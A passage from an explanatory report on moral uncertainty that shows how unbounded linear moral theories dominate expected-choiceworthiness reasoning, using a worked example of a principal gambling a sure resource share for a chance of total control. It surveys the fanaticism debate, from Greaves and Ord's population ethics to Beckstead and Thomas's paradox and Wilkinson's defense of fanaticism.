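# How unbounded linear moral theories dominate expected choiceworthiness, and what the proposed remedies do to gambles over control

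## What does a morally uncertain principal have to decide?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, as opposed to uncertainty about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 either on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if Alice knows all the facts about the nets, she may not know whether she has to buy them, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Similarly, the members of a government considering a carbon tax might agree on every forecast of its effects and still be unsure how to weigh the people it makes poorer now against the people it benefits later.

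Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what a principal should do before anyone has settled the moral question. The principal is the person or group who makes the choice, or for whom an agent acts. Her credence in a moral theory is the probability she assigns to its being true. Each theory assesses her options by their choiceworthiness, the strength of the moral reasons for choosing them. MacAskill and his co-authors leave open whether the credences that matter are the ones she actually has or the ones her evidence supports, but the difference does not affect anything below.

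The simplest answer is to follow the theory with the highest credence, a rule called My Favorite Theory. MacAskill and Ord argue against it in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), partly because its recommendation depends on how finely theories are divided. Under this rule, someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival view follows utilitarianism. If she then distinguishes two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and has 30% credence in each, she follows the rival view instead, although nothing morally important has changed.

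Their other case is a stronger objection to rules that always follow some theory's first choice. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, and half the vial each would give both of them 49. Susan is sure that welfare simply adds up, but she is split evenly between the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as a human's. On the first view she should treat Anne, for 50 units against 49 from splitting. On the second she should treat Charlotte, for 100 against 98. Susan therefore knows that splitting the vial is slightly wrong whichever view is true. Splitting is still sensible, because treating only one patient risks a very large moral loss to avoid a tiny one, but a rule that always follows some theory's first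 choice cannot recommend it.

### The rule, and a case where the less likely theory wins

The rule that MacAskill and Ord defend instead is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. The principal takes each theory's assessment of an option, multiplies it by her credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

C(Tᵢ) is her credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to that theory. She picks the option with the highest total. In Susan's case, the total is 73.5 for splitting the vial and 50 for each alternative.

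This is the ordinary method for choosing under uncertainty about facts, with moral theories in place of possible states of the world. MacAskill and colleagues defend it against the objection that moral theories are either true or false, not matters of chance. They reply that the same is true of mathematics. The thousandth digit of π either is a 7 or is not, yet a person who has not worked it out should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. They also describe Sophie, who thinks it wrong to eat any animal that is a person but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what personhood requires. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to find out which kind she has before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre. The argument does not prove that MEC is right, but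 it does mean that anyone who wants a separate rule for morality has to justify it.

The weighing can go against the theory that the principal thinks more likely. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of an agent who can avoid a trivial social awkwardness only by lying. For illustration, Baker assigns her one-third credence in Kantian deontology, on which lying violates a strict duty, and two-thirds credence in classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness.

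| | Kantian deontology (credence 1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | (1/3)(10) + (2/3)(1) = 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | (1/3)(−100) + (2/3)(2) = −32 |

The agent thinks it twice as likely as not that she ought to lie, yet under MEC she should tell the truth, because the theories differ so much in how large a gap they put between the options. The gap is 110 points on Kantian deontology and one point on utilitarianism, so truth-telling comes out ahead as long as her credence in Kantian deontology is above 1 in 111, or about 0.9%. Such unequal stakes make a lottery over the world's resources a hard case for MEC.

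### Where the common scale comes from

Baker's table puts two theories on one scale, which needs justification. A moral theory may imply that the difference between options A and B is twice the difference between B and C, but this doesn't fix the unit, just as the physics of heat doesn't determine whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose someone multiplies every utilitarian number in the table by 100. The utilitarian still ranks every act and gamble as before, but the expected choiceworthiness of telling the truth is now 70 and that of lying is 100, so the agent should lie. Any multiplier above 55 changes the verdict.

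MEC therefore needs intertheoretic comparisons, which state how large a difference in value on one theory is relative to a difference on another. MacAskill and Ord acknowledge that without them, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and MEC gives no verdict. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) makes the same point about uncertainty over what is fundamentally valuable, and adds that something must explain why these comparisons hold. Some philosophers doubt that any such explanation exists, while more hopeful ones have tried four main ways of finding one.

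- **Shared content.** If two theories agree about some good, that good can supply the common unit. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, imagines Clara, who is sure that pleasure has value and unsure whether beauty does too; a unit of pleasure is worth the same on both of her theories, so she can measure everything else against it. Tarsney claims only that this works for some families of theories.
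- **Statistical structure.** One can rescale each theory until some feature of its numbers comes out equal, such as the distance from best to worst option or the variance. MacAskill and colleagues object that on such a scheme no theory that distinguishes between options at all can have higher stakes than another, although they accept equal variance as a fallback for theories that are truly incomparable.
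- **A universal scale.** MacAskill and his co-authors favor the view that choiceworthiness is a quantity like mass, which options have in absolute amounts. Two moral theories can then disagree about how choiceworthy an act is, just as two physical theories can disagree about how heavy an object is.
- **The agent's own standard.** Jacob Ross suggested starting from judgments about what a person should do while uncertain and reading the comparison off those. If an agent with 10% credence in one theory and 90% in another ought to side with the first, then the first must have at least nine times as much at stake.

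Each approach has a problem. Ross's proposal seems to get the explanation backwards, since people usually judge that an unlikely theory should determine the choice *because* they already think its stakes are high. The universal scale defines what a comparison would consist in but provides no way to find the right one. On that view, every theory has amplified versions, which rank the options identically but make everything matter twice as much, or a thousand times as much. The principal then has to divide her credence among the versions, and MacAskill and colleagues offer her little beyond intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments, the usual methods of moral philosophy.

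### Linear and satiable theories

Theories also differ in how their stakes grow. On a linear theory, value rises in proportion to resources, without limit. Baker's example of an unbounded view is total welfarist consequentialism, on which each additional happy life improves the world by an amount that does not shrink as lives accumulate. The view is appealing because one person's well-being does not seem to matter less just because many other people already exist. If resources convert into happy lives at a steady rate, the theory is also linear in resources.

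On a satiable moral theory, resources beyond some amount add no value. An example is a view on which everyone should have enough for a decent life and it doesn't matter what happens to the surplus. Satiability is stricter than boundedness, which Baker defines as a theory's values always staying between two fixed numbers. A theory is bounded but not satiable if its values keep rising with resources but never reach their upper limit, because more resources always add some value.

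Baker considers a choice between $49 for sure and a fair coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. Someone who values dollars linearly and wants to maximize their expected number takes the coin toss, since it pays $50 on average. A stranded traveler who needs $40 for a ticket home and has no use for the rest takes the $49, because losing the toss would leave her stranded and winning would only give her more money she has no use for. She need not be timid or bad at arithmetic to choose this way.

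### The running example: a sure share or a chance of everything

A lottery over control is a gamble whose prize is control over some or all of the resources that will shape the future. A faction might face one if it could either accept a guaranteed share of power or fight for all of it. The following example was invented for this report.

A principal has a secure claim to 10% of all future resources, and somebody offers her a gamble on the rest. She has three options:

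| Option | What she ends up controlling |
|---|---|
| Keep the share | 10% for certain |
| Stake everything | 100% with probability 0.2, nothing with probability 0.8 |
| Stake half the claim | 100% with probability 0.1, 5% with probability 0.9 |

In the last row the 5% that she holds back is hers whatever happens. If she wins, it forms part of the 100%.

She has credence in just two theories. One is linear, L, and the other is satiable, S. She gives L a credence of p and S the remaining 1 − p. Write x for the share of resources that she ends up with, from 0 to 1. Then:

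- L values the outcome at K × x.
- S values it at x/0.05, up to a maximum of 1.

On S, then, value climbs steeply from nothing to a 5% share and is flat from there on. These are the values of the outcomes that can occur:

| Share held (x) | Value on L | Value on S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05K | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.10K | 1 |
| 1 | K | 1 |

K is the stakes ratio. On the common scale, the gap between having nothing and having total control is K on L and 1 on S, so K times as much is at stake on the linear theory. K is not part of either theory, so the problem of intertheoretic comparison is how to set it. An argument from shared content might put K in the thousands or far higher, while a statistical rescaling would set it from the options themselves. L's lack of an upper limit also enters through K, because a share can never exceed 1 but a linear theory sets no limit on how much the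 whole might be worth.

The principal is now uncertain in two ways at once, about which theory is true and about whether she would win. Tarsney's version of the formula handles both: first work out an option's expected value on each theory, then weight the results by credence. For this case that gives

EC(option) = p × E[K × x] + (1 − p) × E[min(x/0.05, 1)]

where E[ ] is the average over the possible outcomes of the gamble, weighted by their probabilities, and min picks the smaller of the two numbers. The formula takes each theory to be neutral about risk in its own units, so that a 20% chance of some amount of value is exactly as good as a fifth of that amount for sure.

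The example also treats resources, such as a galaxy, a factory or an hour of someone's labor, as equally useful whether L or S is true, so the principal's share serves both theories. This simplification matters later, because real theories might value different things, in different places or at different times, which would leave room for trade between them. The example also gives no value, on either theory, to what other people do with the resources the principal doesn't control. A world run by others would presumably contain some happy lives, but leaving out their value reduces the outcome to the single quantity x.

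One number makes it possible to compare how different rules treat such a gamble. The break-even probability is the lowest chance of total control at which a principal gives up her guaranteed share. To find it, hold the sure share at 10% and vary the chance q of winning everything, with nothing as the alternative, until the gamble is exactly as good as keeping the share. If V(x) is the overall value she puts on holding share x, and V(0) is zero, the point where the two are equal is

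q* = V(0.10) / V(1)

In Baker's choice between a sure $49 and a coin toss for $100, someone who values dollars linearly has a break-even probability of 49%. The coin gives her a 50% chance of winning, so she tosses it. The lower a principal's break-even probability, q*, the longer the odds on which she will risk what she has. In the running example, the chance of winning is 20%, so she prefers staking everything to keeping her share if her q* is below 20%. Her q* depends on p, K and the rule she uses to combine the two theories.

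## Why does an unbounded linear theory decide the matter at low credence?

To apply MEC to the choice between her secure 10% and the two gambles, the principal in the running example first calculates each option's expected value under the linear theory L and under the satiable theory S.

| Option | Expected value on L | Expected value on S |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the share | 0.10K | 1 |
| Stake everything | 0.20K | 0.2 |
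| Stake half the claim | 0.145K | 1 |

Staking everything instead of keeping the share gains 0.1K on L and loses 0.8 on S. She has credence p in L and 1 − p in S, so the weighted gain is larger than the weighted loss when

p × 0.1K > (1 − p) × 0.8, or p/(1 − p) > 8/K

The left side of the second inequality is the odds she gives to L against S. If K is 80, she needs odds of 1 to 10 before the gamble beats the sure share. If K is 1,000,000, odds of about 8 in a million are enough. Someone who is 99.999% confident in S would then rather stake everything than keep her share, even though, according to S, the gamble has an 80% chance of destroying all the value she has and no chance of adding any.

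Once she can also stake half, keeping the share is never the best option. Staking half is better on L and exactly as good on S, because on S a 5% share is worth as much as the whole. Any positive credence in L therefore makes staking half better than keeping the share, whatever K is. Greaves and Ord (2017) describe the general pattern in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*. Suppose someone has 99.9% credence in a theory on which all her options are equally good, and splits the other 0.1% evenly between two theories on which the options differ in value. MEC then ranks her options as if she had 50% credence in each of those two theories. S matters again when she compares staking half with staking everything, and staking everything is the best of the three only if the odds on L exceed about 14.5/K.

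### Why no positive credence is low enough

The same thing happens in any choice where the stakes can grow on one theory and cannot grow on its rivals. Suppose that on one theory, in which the principal has credence p, option A is better than option B by an amount D. On every other theory she takes seriously, B is better than A by at most M. Then A has the higher expected choiceworthiness whenever

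p × D > (1 − p) × M, or D/M > (1 − p)/p

Her credence p fixes the right side of the second inequality, which is 99 if p is 1% and 999,999 if p is one in a million. If D can grow without limit while M stays fixed, D/M eventually exceeds it unless p is exactly zero.

Baker illustrates the point with an agent who has credence 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in what he calls a fanatical one.

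| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Option B | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

She is all but certain that she ought to choose A, and MEC tells her to choose B.

Changing the common scale by a fixed factor does not stop the fanatical theory from deciding the matter when the stakes are high enough. If she multiplies every number on the moderate theory by three, A comes out ahead, by about 30 to 25. But if B's payoff on the fanatical theory is two million instead of one million, B is ahead again, by about 35 to 30. In general, multiplying the values on all the rival theories by a fixed factor c changes the condition to D/M > c(1 − p)/p. The threshold is c times as high, but D can still exceed it. A rescaling can rule this out only if the factor grows with the stakes, as it does on some statistical methods that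 set the scale from the available options.

The argument needs only two premises about the theories: that the stakes on one have no upper limit, and that the stakes on the others have a limit or at least grow much more slowly. Whether real moral theories fit this description is a separate question, which philosophers have studied most fully in population ethics.

### The Total View and its rivals

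Population ethics concerns choices that change how many people will exist, or which ones. An axiology is a ranking of states of affairs from better to worse, usually with a number for the value of each. Greaves and Ord ask what MEC recommends to someone who is unsure which axiology is right. They leave out theories on which some populations are incomparable, or on which the ranking runs in a circle, because nobody has a good account of how to average over those. They compare the following:

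| Axiology | Value of a population |
|---|---|
| Total View | Average well-being × number of people |
| Average View | Average well-being |
| Variable value views (two versions) | Average well-being, or a dampened version of it, × a factor that rises with numbers toward a ceiling |
| Presentism | Total well-being of past and present people only |
| Necessitarianism | Total well-being of the people who will exist whatever one chooses |
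| Critical-level views | (Average well-being − a fixed level α) × number of people |

Presentism and necessitarianism are person-affecting views, which try to capture the idea that making people happy is good but creating happy people is neutral. On a critical-level view, an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above α. The Total View is the critical-level view with α = 0. Greaves and Ord first set aside the other critical-level views and show that the Total View swamps, or in their term "overpowers", every other view on the list in three scenarios, provided that the populations are large enough.

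The first scenario adds one person whose life is worth living but whose well-being is below the average. On the Total View, the world improves by exactly her well-being, however many people there already are. On the Average View, the world gets worse because she lowers the average, but this effect shrinks toward zero as the population grows. On the variable value views, the change also shrinks toward zero. On the person-affecting views, the change is zero at any population size, since she does not exist yet and will not exist unless someone adds her.

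Suppose n people have an average well-being of 50, and the new person would have 10. Adding the person raises the total by 10 and lowers the average by 40/(n + 1). If a principal has 1% credence in the Total View and 99% in the Average View, and a point of average well-being counts for as much as a point of total well-being, then adding the person has the higher expected value when n is above 395. If a point of average well-being counted for a million times as much, n would have to reach about 396 million, which is still far fewer people than are alive today.

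This result reverses the intuition behind the variable value views. Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng, who proposed such views, wanted below-average additions to be good in small populations and bad in large ones. A principal who follows MEC and divides her credence between the Total View and the Average View is more likely to side with the Average View when the population is small, and sides with the Total View when it is large.

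In the second scenario, humanity can take a risky action that slightly raises the well-being of the present generation but might cause extinction. Future people, if there are any, would be better off on average than present people, even with the improvement. On the Total View, the expected loss from the risky action is the added chance of extinction multiplied by all the well-being in the future. This loss grows without limit as the possible future population grows. On a person-affecting view, only the small benefit to people already alive counts, and its size doesn't depend on how many people might come later. On the Average View and the variable value views, the stakes are also limited once the levels of well-being are fixed. The Total View therefore overpowers its rivals here too, but because its own stakes grow rather than because its rivals' stakes shrink, as they did in the first scenario.

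The third scenario is a decision about settling other planets. Settling them would somewhat reduce the well-being of people alive at the time but create n new populations with lives worth living. On the Total View, the case for settling grows in proportion to n. On the person-affecting views, settling is only a loss. On the Average View, it might be good or bad, depending on how well the settlers live compared with everyone else, but by a limited amount either way.

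Greaves and Ord also show that the gap in expected value moves in only one direction as the population is scaled up, so once the Total View has determined the verdict, a still larger population never reverses it. They show too that the gap grows without limit, so an action that only slightly raises the chance of settling space can still win if enough people might live there. A lottery over control likewise offers a small chance of a very large amount.

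### How large the stakes might be

A limit result does not show whether the actual future is large enough, so Greaves and Ord make rough estimates for a principal who has credence in only two theories, the Total View and a person-affecting view. They assume that a given improvement in an existing person's life has the same value on both.

| | Extinction risk | Space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to present people | 0.1% of lifetime well-being | 10% of quality of life for 100 years |
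| What the cost buys | A 1 in 100,000 reduction in the chance of imminent extinction | 100,000 settled planets |
| Future at stake | One million years, with seven billion people per century | 200,000 years per planet, a tenth of Earth's population, half the quality of life |
| Total View's stakes against the person-affecting view's | 99 to 1 | 100 million to 1 |

In the extinction case, one million years is 10,000 centuries, so the future contains 10,000 times as many people as the present generation. On the Total View, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving that future is worth a tenth of the present generation's total well-being, while the sacrifice is a thousandth of that total. The benefit is therefore 100 times the sacrifice. The sacrifice is a loss on both theories, so the net benefit on the Total View is 99 times the sacrifice. The principal should make the sacrifice if her credence in the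 Total View is more than about 1% of her credence in the person-affecting view.

Settling 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each gives 20 billion planet-years. If each planet has a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life, these are worth about a billion years of life on Earth. The loss to be outweighed is only ten years, so a credence of about 1 in 100 million in the Total View is enough to favor settlement.

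The extinction estimate is much more sensitive to its assumptions than the settlement estimate. If the sacrifice reduced extinction risk by only 1 in a million, the ratio would fall to 9 to 1, and at 1 in 10 million the sacrifice would no longer be worth making even on the Total View. For settlement, Greaves and Ord claim that the Total View would still overpower its rival, at any remotely reasonable credences, with only ten settlements that lasted a thousand years each. That is slightly too strong, since the ratio would then be about 49 to 1 and the principal would need roughly 2% credence in the Total View. But the settled future would have to be two million times smaller for the ratio to fall that far.

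Other estimates of the future's size lead to the same conclusion. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that the expected number of future people is at least tens of trillions, compared with seven billion alive at the time. They infer that even a very small credence in total utilitarianism would determine nearly every decision that affects humanity's long-term future. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Teruji Thomas imagines a good future with 10²⁰ flourishing lives, about 14 billion for each person in a population of seven billion.

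To estimate K, suppose that on S only a decent life for the people alive now matters, that L is the Total View, and that a unit of well-being counts the same on both. K is then roughly the number of lives that all future resources could support, divided by the number of people alive now. With the million-year future in the extinction estimate, K is about 10,000, and staking everything beats keeping the share once the odds on L exceed 0.08%. With 10²⁰ lives, odds above one in a billion are enough.

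All of this depends on comparing the theories by content they share, here the well-being of existing people. Greaves and Ord report that overpowering is much harder to produce under methods that instead equalize some statistical feature of the theories, and that it occurs under only some versions of those methods.

### Theories that are not swamped

Critical-level views also assign values that grow without limit, so the Total View does not always win. If a principal has credence in several of these views, MEC merges them into one. Each has the form (average − α) × number, so their credence-weighted sum does too, and its critical level is the weighted average of the individual levels. In Greaves and Ord's example, 40% credence in the Total View and 10% in a view with critical level α have the same effect as 50% credence in a single view with critical level α/5.

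If α is 20, the merged level is 4. Extra lives at a well-being of 10 are then good, and the principal's verdicts on extinction and settlement match those of the Total View. Extra lives at a well-being of 3 are bad, and adding more of them makes the outcome worse. Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to expect future lives to lie above the merged level, in which case the correction changes little. But if the lives would be mediocre, or if the principal gives a lot of credence to views with a high critical level, the merged view could override all her other theories and count against a large population.

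Swamping also fails when another theory has equally unbounded stakes on the other side. Greaves and Ord's example is the "Reverse Total View", which gives every state of affairs the negative of its value on the Total View. At equal credence the two cancel exactly, however large the population is. Nobody believes the Reverse Total View, and Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious axiology, apart from critical-level views, meets the condition for resisting the Total View. To meet it in the extinction case, a theory would have to imply that the risky action is better by an amount that grows without limit as the number of future people at risk increases.

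That conclusion may be premature. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (Rozendal, 2019) argues that the Total View is not the only unbounded view and points to asymmetric ones, on which bad lives count against a future more heavily than good lives count in its favor. On a strongly asymmetric view, a future in which most lives go well and some go terribly can be bad overall, and doubling the number of people makes it twice as bad. If a principal had credence in both this view and the Total View, her bounded theories would still hardly matter. Her choices about the long-term future would depend on how the two unbounded theories compare in credence and in stakes per person, and on how much suffering she expects the future to contain.

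### Amplified theories

So far the stakes have come from the size of the world, but amplified theories have high stakes because everything matters more under them. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the idea of amplification is meaningful, although it can seem empty because an amplified theory yields the same verdicts as the original when the principal is certain of it.

In one example, a woman thinks that her friends' and relatives' welfare matters more than strangers' because relationships confer extra value. She then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. She could decide that relationships add no value, which lowers her family to the level of strangers, or that she stands in a morally important relationship to every human being, which raises strangers to the level of her family. Both views are utilitarian and rank her options identically, but more is at stake on the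 second. They also differ on why helping someone is good and which reactions are fitting. On the first view she might be disappointed to have lost something of value, while on the second she might feel a new connection with people she has never met.

In another of their examples, Ursula used to think that wrongful acts were ten times as bad as wrongful omissions and now thinks they are equally bad. If she now thinks omissions are worse than she had believed, she may be horrified that she has let people die. If she instead thinks acts are less bad, she may judge people who have killed less harshly.

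In the running example, each amplified version of L has its own K, and under MEC the principal averages these values, weighted by her credence in each version. An unlikely version can greatly change this average if its K is large enough. Suppose that she has 1% credence in L and is sure that K is 10. Her break-even probability is then 91.7%, so she keeps her share rather than take a 20% chance of everything. Now suppose that she moves a thousandth of her credence in L to a version on which K is 1,000,000, which gives that version a credence of 1 in 100,000. The average K rises to about 1,010, her break-even probability drops to 18%, and she takes the gamble.

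Greaves and Ord call a theory "hysterical" if everything is a million times more important on it than on the natural version. They think a principal can easily avoid being overpowered by such theories by giving them very low credence, which seems reasonable to them anyway. But no fixed low credence is enough, because there is always a theory with a larger multiplier. Her credence has to keep falling faster than the stakes rise. For example, L has versions with K multiplied by 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If her credence falls by a factor of ten at each step, every version adds the same amount to the average, and the sum has no limit. If it falls by a factor of twenty, each version adds half as much as the one before, and the sum is finite.

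Baker doubts that she could have grounds for such a steep decline. Philosophers usually choose between moral theories by their verdicts and explanations, and he argues that an amplified theory matches the original in both. It is also about as simple and general. That leaves intuition about how much morality matters, which he doubts can rule out every extreme version. He also argues that the belief that a theory is fanatical can be too unreliable to count as knowledge. Suppose someone dismisses a theory because it multiplies the stakes by k, the smallest factor that counts as fanatical. They could easily have judged a theory with a factor just below k the same way, and they would have been wrong.

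Baker directs these arguments at the proposal that a principal may ignore any theory she knows to be false, and they have some force against it. They do not show how much credence extreme amplifications deserve. MacAskill and colleagues think ordinary moral reasoning can help here, because the versions worth taking seriously explain why things matter as much as they do. Someone who gives up partiality has reasons to adopt one of the two utilitarian views above, but no reason to adopt a third on which strangers matter a million times more than she had thought. MacAskill and colleagues also find it clearly implausible that an extra year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times more on one theory of welfare than on another. These are good reasons for low credence in arbitrary multipliers, but they do not show that credence should decline at the required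 rate.

Amplification can favor S as easily as it favors linear theories. A version of S with a million times the usual stakes would make the principal refuse to risk her 5%. If she considers arbitrary multipliers on both sides, both averages may grow without limit, and MEC then gives no verdict. The case for gambling is more robust when K is large because of the enormous number of lives the future could contain, since that number doesn't affect the stakes on S.

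### Almost neutral about risk

When L swamps S, the principal's attitude to risk comes almost entirely from L. Her break-even probability is

q* = V(0.10)/V(1) = (0.1pK + 1 − p)/(pK + 1 − p)

With K at 1,000,000, it falls quickly as her credence in L rises:

| Credence in L | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 55% |
| 8 in a million | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.9% |
| 1% | 10.009% |
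| 50% | 10.0001% |

At 1% credence in L, she is 99% confident that a 5% share is worth as much as total control. Even so, she will trade a guaranteed 10% share for a 10.01% chance of total control and an 89.99% chance of nothing. Raising her credence in L from 1% to 50% lowers the chance of total control she requires by less than 0.01 percentage points.

The break-even probability never drops below 10%, however. The formula can also be written as

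q* = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − p)/(pK + 1 − p)

and the second term is positive as long as she has any credence in S. A 10% chance of everything is an exactly fair price for a 10% share. At those odds, L is indifferent, because the gamble and the sure share are both worth 0.1K. On S the sure share is worth 1 and the gamble 0.1, so the slightest credence in S tips the choice toward keeping the share. At a 9% chance, the gamble is worse on both theories. A person who was fond of risk would accept some gambles at worse than fair odds, and this principal never does.

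Her near-neutrality comes from L's linearity, and unboundedness alone would not produce it. Suppose instead that value were K × √x, where x is the share and K could again be arbitrarily large. This theory would swamp S in the same way. But a 10% share would then be worth about 32% as much as total control, so the principal's break-even probability would settle near 32%, and she would turn down a 20% chance of total control.

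## Is this a fault in the rule or a correct response to high stakes?

When K is 1,000,000, a principal who gives the linear theory L a credence of 1 in 10,000 will trade a sure 10% share for an 11% chance of total control. Critics call this fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh a certain modest good. The tiny probability here is her credence in L, not her 11% chance of winning.

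### When a theory's stakes are infinite

The problem is clearest when a theory's stakes are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, which assigns a value of 10 to saving the lives and −0.01 to the lie. He has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible. The natural way to represent absolutism is to give lying a value of minus infinity. Lying then has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so MEC forbids it, although it seems obvious that Doug should lie.

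Jacob Ross suggested either accepting the verdict or denying that a rational person has more than an infinitesimal credence in such theories. MacAskill and colleagues reject both responses. If Doug had zero credence in absolutism, no evidence could change his mind, yet he would have reason to reconsider if all his intellectual peers came to believe it after long reflection. Even an infinitesimal credence seems too low for a view that Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe held, at least on some readings.

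We can't just accept MEC's verdict, because it doesn't give a stable one. Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting ten people die is absolutely wrong, so not lying might be infinitely wrong too. Any option is infinitely right on some theory and infinitely wrong on another. The average of plus infinity and minus infinity is undefined, so MEC cannot rank any option above any other. MacAskill and his co-authors admit that this "simply breaks MEC".

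One of the two repairs Baker considers is to choose the option with the highest chance of an infinite good, after subtracting its chance of an infinite evil. This rule can rank options again, but it ignores finite values. Baker imagines two options that each offer a tiny chance of infinite good, an even smaller chance of infinite evil, and a near certainty of extreme suffering on an enormous scale. A third option guarantees an astronomical but finite amount of whatever is best in life. The repaired rule requires choosing one of the first two.

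The other repair uses surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities, such as ω, that behave more like ordinary numbers. Since ω − ω is zero, the paralysis disappears. But a millionth of ω is still larger than every finite number, so a theory with stakes of ω outweighs theories with finite stakes at any credence that isn't infinitesimal. So with infinite stakes, MEC either fails to rank the options or ranks them by the infinite-stakes theories alone.

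MacAskill and colleagues have two replies of their own, both about how to compare the theories. The first is that absolutism might only rank options, with no fact about how much worse lying is than letting people die. They would then combine it with other theories by a voting method that scores options by their rank, so it could not dominate the others. This reply does not work against L, which specifies how large the differences are.

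Second, Doug could match the two theories on the badness of lying instead of on the value of a life. Lying is then infinitely bad on utilitarianism too, and so saving lives, which matters far more on that theory, is also infinitely important. They find this comparison less natural, so they suggest that he divide his credence between the two ways of matching. On their figures, he should lie if his credence in the second version of utilitarianism is at least a 99th of his credence in absolutism. With the values given above, a 999th would be enough. Doug then reaches the right answer, but only because one theory with infinite stakes outweighs another. The ordinary version of utilitarianism still has no effect, even though he may have nearly all his credence in it.

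### Is the problem special to morality?

MacAskill and colleagues mainly give a different reply, that fanaticism is not unique to moral uncertainty because uncertainty about facts also produces it. Someone who is certain about morality should still give some probability to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, or to future science producing astronomically good outcomes. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in Pascal's Mugging, where a mugger promises an astronomical amount of value in return for a wallet. If the victim gives the promise any positive probability, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value when the promised amount is large enough. MacAskill and colleagues think nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution, but they expect that whatever works best for uncertainty about facts will also work best for uncertainty about morality.

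This reply gives a reason not to single out MEC, but it doesn't settle whether the principal should take the gamble. If the best solution for factual uncertainty is to accept fanaticism, she should. If it is to limit how much value an outcome can have or to ignore small probabilities, MEC needs to change. The reply also depends on the solution carrying over to moral uncertainty, which Baker disputes.

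### The devil's deals

There may be no painless solution to carry over. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

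| Number of swaps | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like a good one, but someone who makes all 50,000 has given up a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

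- **Recklessness.** For any sure payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however small, there is some finite prize for which it is better to take the gamble. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the prize, however vast, makes up for a minute loss of probability.
- **Intransitivity.** One gamble can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

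The proof starts with a sure payoff. If the ranking is not timid, lowering the probability slightly and raising the prize enough always gives a better gamble. Repeating this brings the probability below any chosen level in a finite number of steps. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the ranking is reckless. The proof doesn't depend on the exact numbers or the kind of good at stake.

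MEC is transitive. It is also reckless whenever the possible stakes have no upper limit, because for any positive credence in L, MEC favors staking everything if K is large enough.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity is worse than it looks, though it may seem the easiest of the three to accept because it isn't absurd to stop the devil at some point. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. On a timid ranking, this might be no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. It would clearly be an improvement if the machine instead saved 10,000 lives, except that 1% of the time it malfunctioned and saved 999. A the second change makes it save 100,000 lives, or 998 when it malfunctions. After a thousand such changes, a malfunctioning machine saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. If every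 change was an improvement and the ranking is transitive, this is better than the original raffle, which contradicts the timid ranking.

Giving up transitivity doesn't much help someone who has to act. A principal might prefer each of the devil's deals to the one before and also prefer the first to the last. She would then pay to exchange the last deal for the first, and the devil could make her the same offers again.

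### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues for accepting the reckless option. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value theory favors the research even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive too, but he doesn't trust the intuition. He cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another study, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk.

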